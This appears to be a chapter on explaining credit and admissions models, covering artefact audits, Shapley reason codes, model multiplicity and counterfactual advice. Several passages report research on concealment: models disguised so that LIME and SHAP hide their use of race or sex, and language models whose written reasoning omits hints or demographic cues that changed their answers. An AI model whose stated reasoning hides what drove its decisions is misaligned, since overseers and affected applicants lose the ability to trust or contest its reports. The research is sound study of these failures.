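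Concepts are easier to read than pixels, but in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment somebody had to choose the right one. A newer approach extracts concepts from inside a language model, so that nobody needs to list them first. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies it to classifiers that detect malicious instructions to chatbots, and combines it with a test. The researchers train a classifier on several data sets, leave one out, train it again and compare the weights on each concept:

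r = weight without the data set / weight with it

A concept with r near 1 is useful across collections. If r is near zero or negative, the concept's weight came from one collection, as happened with the formatting of emails in one case. A university could run the same check on essays from different years, and a lender on loans from different branches, but neither would find an artefact present in every year or branch.

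Follow-up tests are the most convincing reply, because they can rule out false alarms quickly. If a heatmap wrongly highlights a tag, an engineer can swap the tag between two images and find out within an hour that the network ignores it. DeGrave et al. and Kauffmann et al. both used such tests. But a test cannot help with the artefacts at issue here, which no explanation or analyst has pointed to.

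Newer trials also examine less extreme faults. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier tests on text for covering only extreme cases. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and measured the network's reliance on the patch by adding it to pictures of ships. The researchers then explained the network's answers for those altered pictures, so they too began with pictures that contained the artefact. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) extends the work on false alarms to tables and text. It adds irrelevant features, such as the word "peach", to test cases after training and checks whether they distort the explanations. Its proposed correction made the explanations more robust for every data set and method tested.

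These trials strengthen the case for software that searches for artefacts. They do not overturn the 2022 study's result, because they measure how well a method performs, not whether a person who suspects nothing will find the fault.

### An experiment with loan files or essays

A test for lending would need auditors who do that job and records like the ones they normally see. Researchers could take real loan files and plant several kinds of artefact:

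- a credit score that appears in a different format in the files of most defaulters;
- a weak trace of the outcome spread across 20 columns;
- a missing group of refused applicants, like those whom the loan officer turned away at the invented branch.

For admissions, researchers could plant a stock phrase in highly rated essays, or make ratings rise with essay length. They would train faulty and sound models that score similarly on held-out data, then confirm each fault with a swap test. For the fault involving missing applicants, they would instead use the outcomes they had hidden.

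Bank staff who normally check models would then review a mixture of both, without knowing what the researchers had planted or how many models were faulty. A random half of the staff would receive only test results, including accuracy by group and on loans from a later period. The other half would also receive Shapley values for individual applicants and for groups of similar ones. Both halves would have the same amount of time. The researchers would count how many faulty models each half rejected, how often they named the right artefact, and how many sound models they rejected.

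If 30% of auditors found an artefact from test results alone and 50% found it with explanations, a study would need about 93 auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if each auditor reviewed several models. A third group, given no explanations but free to design its own tests, would show whether the money would be better spent on such tests.

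Explanation methods may well reveal some unsuspected artefacts and not others. They should help most with the oddly formatted credit score, which is a single column with an obvious flaw. They could do harm when applicants are missing from the data, because even an accurate explanation might wrongly reassure an auditor.

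## Whether the reasons given to applicants are true and usable

An auditor can spend weeks on a model and follow up anything odd in its explanations, but a refused applicant usually gets only a few phrases in a letter. If lenders owe her reasons, those phrases must be true, meaning that they name what actually lowered her score. They must also help her qualify next time or contest the decision. A reason can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, "length of residence" may be true, but she can do nothing to change it except wait.

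### From a score to a few phrases

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a method that they developed at the American bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve and divides the difference between the two scores among the inputs:

f(xᴰ) − f(xᴬ) = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

Here xᴰ is the declined file, xᴬ is the approved one, f is the predicted risk on the logarithmic scale that scorecards use, and each E is one input's share of the difference. The shares are Shapley values, with the approved applicant as the starting point. The lender can group related inputs into one factor. It then ranks the factors and turns the top few into reason codes.

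A lender's explanation can lose accuracy at each step, starting with the choice of comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who has a recent serious missed payment and uses 53% of her credit limit. The missed payment is her main problem when she is compared with a broad group of people who narrowly passed. If she is instead compared with people who passed despite similar payment histories, her main problem is her card use, because they use only 27% of their limits on average.

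Grouping features before ranking them can hide an important reason for a refusal or reveal one. Suppose recent missed payments add 2.0 to an applicant's risk, her long record of older accounts subtracts 1.5, and recent enquiries add 0.8. If the lender combines the first two as "credit history", their total is 0.5 and enquiries rank first, although the missed payments raised her risk the most. But if ten near-identical measures of card use add 0.2 each, they all rank below enquiries unless the lender groups them, which brings their total to 2.0.

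Factors that matter only in combination cause another problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine the Wells Fargo method and give this example:

| Factor | Effect on risk | Share under the method | Fall in risk if the lender corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short credit history** | 4, only together with high card use | 2 | 4 |
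| **High card use** | 4, only together with a short history | 2 | 4 |
| **Missed payments** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Enquiries** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. If the card-use figure were a clerical error, correcting it would help this applicant more than correcting either listed factor, but the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case but fail in others. If a lender applies one penalty to anyone with either of two faults, an applicant with both gains nothing from correcting just one, so this ranking would leave both faults out of her notice.

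The last step is to put the reasons into words. Blattner and colleagues point out that a lender may have to compress hundreds or thousands of inputs into four codes. They could not measure how much accuracy is lost in doing so, because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs. The Earnest case, where staff allegedly picked another reason when the menu lacked the real one, shows that a lender can also report a wrong reason after a correct calculation.

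### How well the tools find the real factors

Blattner and colleagues tested the earlier steps with tools from seven companies and some free software. For each of 3,000 refused applicants, each tool listed four inputs that had counted against the applicant. They then improved those four inputs in the applicant's file and ran the model again. If a tool had found the real factors, the predicted risk should fall further than after improving four inputs chosen at random. Some tools passed easily, while others did no better than random choice.

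The tools often gave the same applicant different reasons. On a logistic regression, two tools based on Shapley values agreed on an average of 2.4 out of four reasons. On the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, they agreed on 1.3, and two tools based on LIME agreed on only 0.3. Some of these disagreements are harmless, since "60 days late on a mortgage" and "90 days late on a mortgage" would probably lead to the same reason code. Grouping similar inputs raised the agreement between the Shapley tools on the complex models to 1.8, but about half of an applicant's reasons could still depend on which tool her lender used.

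Lenders do not always check that the reasons they give applicants are accurate. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car-loan companies, some of whose models used more than a thousand inputs. Examiners found that the companies had not confirmed that their method of selecting reasons was accurate, and told them to test it. The companies later submitted reports of their tests, but the CFPB has not published how many earlier notices were wrong.

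### Explanations that conceal a biased model

These errors are accidental, but in 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that someone could also mislead applicants and regulators on purpose. They built models that decided real cases by race or sex alone, using data that included German loan applicants and American defendants. They then disguised the models so that LIME and SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values, often ranked an irrelevant feature first and race or sex lower. The deception worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

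The experiment means that a regulator who suspects a lender of cheating cannot rely on explanations alone, even from a standard method, though it does not show that any lender has cheated in this way. Comparing the model's decisions about real men and women would still have exposed the bias, because those decisions had not changed.

### Equally accurate models that refuse different people

Even a true reason applies only to the model that the lender happened to choose. Suppose two models are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants. They make identical decisions if they are wrong about the same people, but they disagree about 200 people if they have no mistakes in common. In that case, the lender cannot use accuracy to choose between their decisions.

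In 2022, Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas examined model multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models for the same task. They distinguish models that decide individual cases differently from models that make the same decisions in different ways. For example, two models might both refuse a borrower, one because of her card use and the other because of her credit enquiries. Both notices would be true, but what she would have to change to qualify would depend on which model the lender used.

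Blattner and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. Their XGBoost model and larger neural network had similar AUCs, but when both were explained with the same kind of Shapley tool, only 30% of the reasons matched, which was the highest overlap for any pair of models.

Black and colleagues also see multiplicity as an opportunity, because a lender can pick the fairest of several equally good models. CFPB examiners found evidence of this at credit card companies whose models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. For most of the models they reviewed, they identified alternatives using the same type of algorithm that appeared to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well.

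When equally accurate models disagree about an applicant (multiplicity), the reason given for refusing her is a weaker justification. "Your card use was too high" suggests that any sensible lender would have objected, even though another equally accurate model might have approved her. The lender could tell her this, or send her file to a loan officer whenever its candidate models disagree. The review would take staff time, but only for cases where the choice of model decides the outcome.

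### Reasons written by a language model

A language model that rates essays can also write a reason for its rating, such as "the argument lacks evidence". It generates this reason like any other text, by choosing likely words, so the reason may not describe what affected the rating. Researchers test such reasons by changing one thing in the input. If the model's answer changes but its stated reasons never mention the altered detail, those reasons are incomplete at best.

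In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The hints were artificial, but a university would have a similar problem if a model rated an essay higher because it named a famous school, while the model's written reasons praised only the prose.

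In the same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks ran a test closer to admissions. They asked language models to screen job applicants and changed only details that suggested race or sex. When the instructions included realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this.

Katie Matton and colleagues, also in 2025, proposed a more general check. They used a second language model to rewrite a question with one idea altered, such as a person's sex, and measured how much the answer changed. They then compared the ideas that affected the answer with those the explanation presented as important. On questions about social stereotypes, explanations could leave out the influence of a person's identity. A university could use this method on its applicants' essays. If the stated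 reason for a low rating is a lack of evidence, and that reason is true, adding evidence should raise the rating.

None of these experiments used admissions essays, and newer models may do better. The result also depends on how researchers define a true reason. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two common tests for explanations that pick out part of a text. The first checks whether the model gives the same answer when given only the chosen passage, and the second checks whether the answer changes when that passage is deleted. If an essay describes volunteering in two paragraphs, and either one is enough for a high rating, an explanation that picks out just one of them passes the first test and fails the second. A university that reports "faithful" explanations should therefore say which test it used.

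### The smallest change that would lead to approval

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that institutions should give people counterfactual explanations, which do not require anyone to understand the model. The lender looks for the file x′ that is closest to the applicant's file x and would pass:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ T

Here f is now a score for which higher is better, and T is the pass mark. In practice, a program can minimise λ(f(x′) − T)² + d(x, x′) and increase λ until the score is close enough to the pass mark. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance as

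d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much input k normally varies between people. Dividing by it puts dollars and percentages on a common scale.

Take a lender with a pass mark of 400 and this scorecard:

score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands − 2 × percentage of card limit used

An applicant who earns $40,000 and uses 60% of her card limit scores 300 + 160 − 120 = 340. The lender could advise her to cut her card use to 30%, which would raise her score to 400. She would also reach 400 if she earned $55,000 and left her card use alone. If the median absolute deviation is $15,000 for income and 20 percentage points for card use, the rise in income is a distance of 15/15 = 1.0 and the cut in card use is 30/20 = 1.5, so the formula would select the rise in income. This mathematically smallest change is not the easiest one, because few people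 can raise their pay by $15,000 on a lender's advice.

Nair and colleagues suggest searching only among the inputs that an applicant can change. But she may not be able to change one input alone, because a single action can affect several, as Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020. For example, someone who changes jobs to earn more also restarts her length of employment at zero. The applicant with high card use could ask for a higher limit instead of paying off her debt, but the request might add an enquiry to her record.

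Advice about one or two inputs is also often not enough. When Blattner and colleagues improved the four inputs that a tool had named, only 11% to 38% of refused applicants crossed the threshold, depending on which of the participating companies' own models was used. On the researchers' standard models, no tool reached 38%. They found that improving broader groups of related inputs was a more plausible route to approval.

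### Advice that goes out of date

Suppose the applicant spends six months paying down her cards and reduces her card use to 30%. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model on newer loans, and the weight on card use changes from −2 to −3.

| Card use | Score, old model | Score, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 340 | 280 |
| **30%** | 400 | 370 |
| **20%** | 420 | 400 |

The lender refuses her again, even though she has done exactly what it advised. The advice was true when she received it, and the new model may also be right, since heavy card use could have become a stronger sign of trouble. But she has arranged her finances around a rule that no longer exists, and she would find it hard to believe a second letter telling her to reach 20%.

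A lender could build in a margin. If it had told her to aim for 20%, she would have passed under both models, though it could not have known how large a margin she needed. A margin also makes the target harder, so some people who would have managed 30% will give up. Alternatively, the lender could promise to honour its advice for six months. It would then bear the cost of changing its model, which seems fair because it controls when the model changes. It could limit that cost by requiring that the rest of her file has not got worse.

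Nair and colleagues also warn that the boundary between approval and refusal is estimated from past loans, so a change that only just moves an applicant across it is fragile even before anyone retrains the model.

### What people do with explanations

People may prefer counterfactuals to other explanations without understanding them better. Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those who saw no explanation, but no more accurately than those who were told the cause of each decision. They were nevertheless more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. Participants also found explanations about categories, such as whether someone had eaten, easier to understand than explanations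 about quantities, which make up most of the inputs in a loan file.

Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge how fair automated decisions were, including loan decisions. The style of explanation affected their judgments mainly when they could compare several styles. A refused borrower sees only one letter, so changing the style of explanation may do little to change how fairly she feels she was treated.

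There is better evidence that information can change behaviour. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman (2021) ran an experiment with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers, some of whom received emails encouraging them to look at their credit score. Borrowers who were sent the emails were slightly less likely to fall behind on payments. The result suggests that a simple prompt can help some borrowers, although these were not people whom a lender had just refused.

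The strongest practical case for giving reasons may be that they help people correct errors in their credit reports. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people went through their reports with expert help. About a quarter found and disputed a possible error that could affect their score. About a fifth had at least one report changed as a result, 13% saw their score change, and 5% moved into a better risk category. Most people check their reports without an expert, so they would probably find fewer errors. A reason code that names the right factor could partly make up for this by showing them where to look.

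When the FTC went back to participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, nearly 70% still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong. The study could not establish how many were right.

Lenders do not routinely publish how often an explanation leads them to reverse a refusal. The refused Apple Card applicants who later got the card did so by improving their records, not by showing that the bank had been wrong. Health insurance gives a rough idea of what can happen when people contest decisions. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that people appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal marketplace denied in 2023. The insurers upheld 56% of the denials that were appealed and changed the other 44%. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so this does not mean that 44% of all denials were wrong. Even so,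 a right to contest decisions can help the people who use it but have little effect overall when so few do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union treats the main purpose of an explanation as letting people contest the decision. In the case of the woman refused a phone contract, it held that people cannot fully use their right to challenge an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

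### A true reason that justifies nothing

The hypothetical lender whose model favours branch customers could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she was refused because she applied online. She could then apply at a branch, where the same model would approve her. The explanation is true and usable, but it does not justify the refusal, because applying online did not make her more likely to default.

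To justify a refusal, the lender has to defend its rule as well as report it. It needs evidence that the factor predicts default among the people it is judging, and it must be allowed to use that factor. In a footnote to its 2023 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB warned that a lender may name a factor accurately and still break the law by using it. The circular also cites a 2008 complaint in which the FTC alleged that the lender CompuCredit had cut customers' credit because they spent money at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. Telling those customers the reason would have let them object but would not have made the rule fair.

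Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish how far a factor moved an applicant's score from how much evidence about default it adds to the rest of her file. Suppose people with otherwise similar files have a 10% risk of default, and learning about her card use raises her risk to 20%. Her odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, so the card use adds ln(2.25) = 0.81 units of evidence. A factor can move the score a lot but add little evidence if it repeats what other factors, such as missed payments, already show.

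This check would not help the online applicant, however. Among the lender's 1,700 past loans, the default rate was 7.5% overall and 10% for online customers, so applying online appears to supply 0.31 units of evidence against her. Among all 2,000 applicants, including those the officer refused, the true figure is about −0.11, slightly in her favour. The lender cannot calculate that figure because it does not know whether the refused applicants would have defaulted.

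An appeal might not help her either. A reviewer would confirm that she had applied online and that the model had used this fact correctly, and would uphold the refusal. Nothing in her file is wrong, so she could win only if someone challenged the rule itself with evidence about other applicants, which she does not have.
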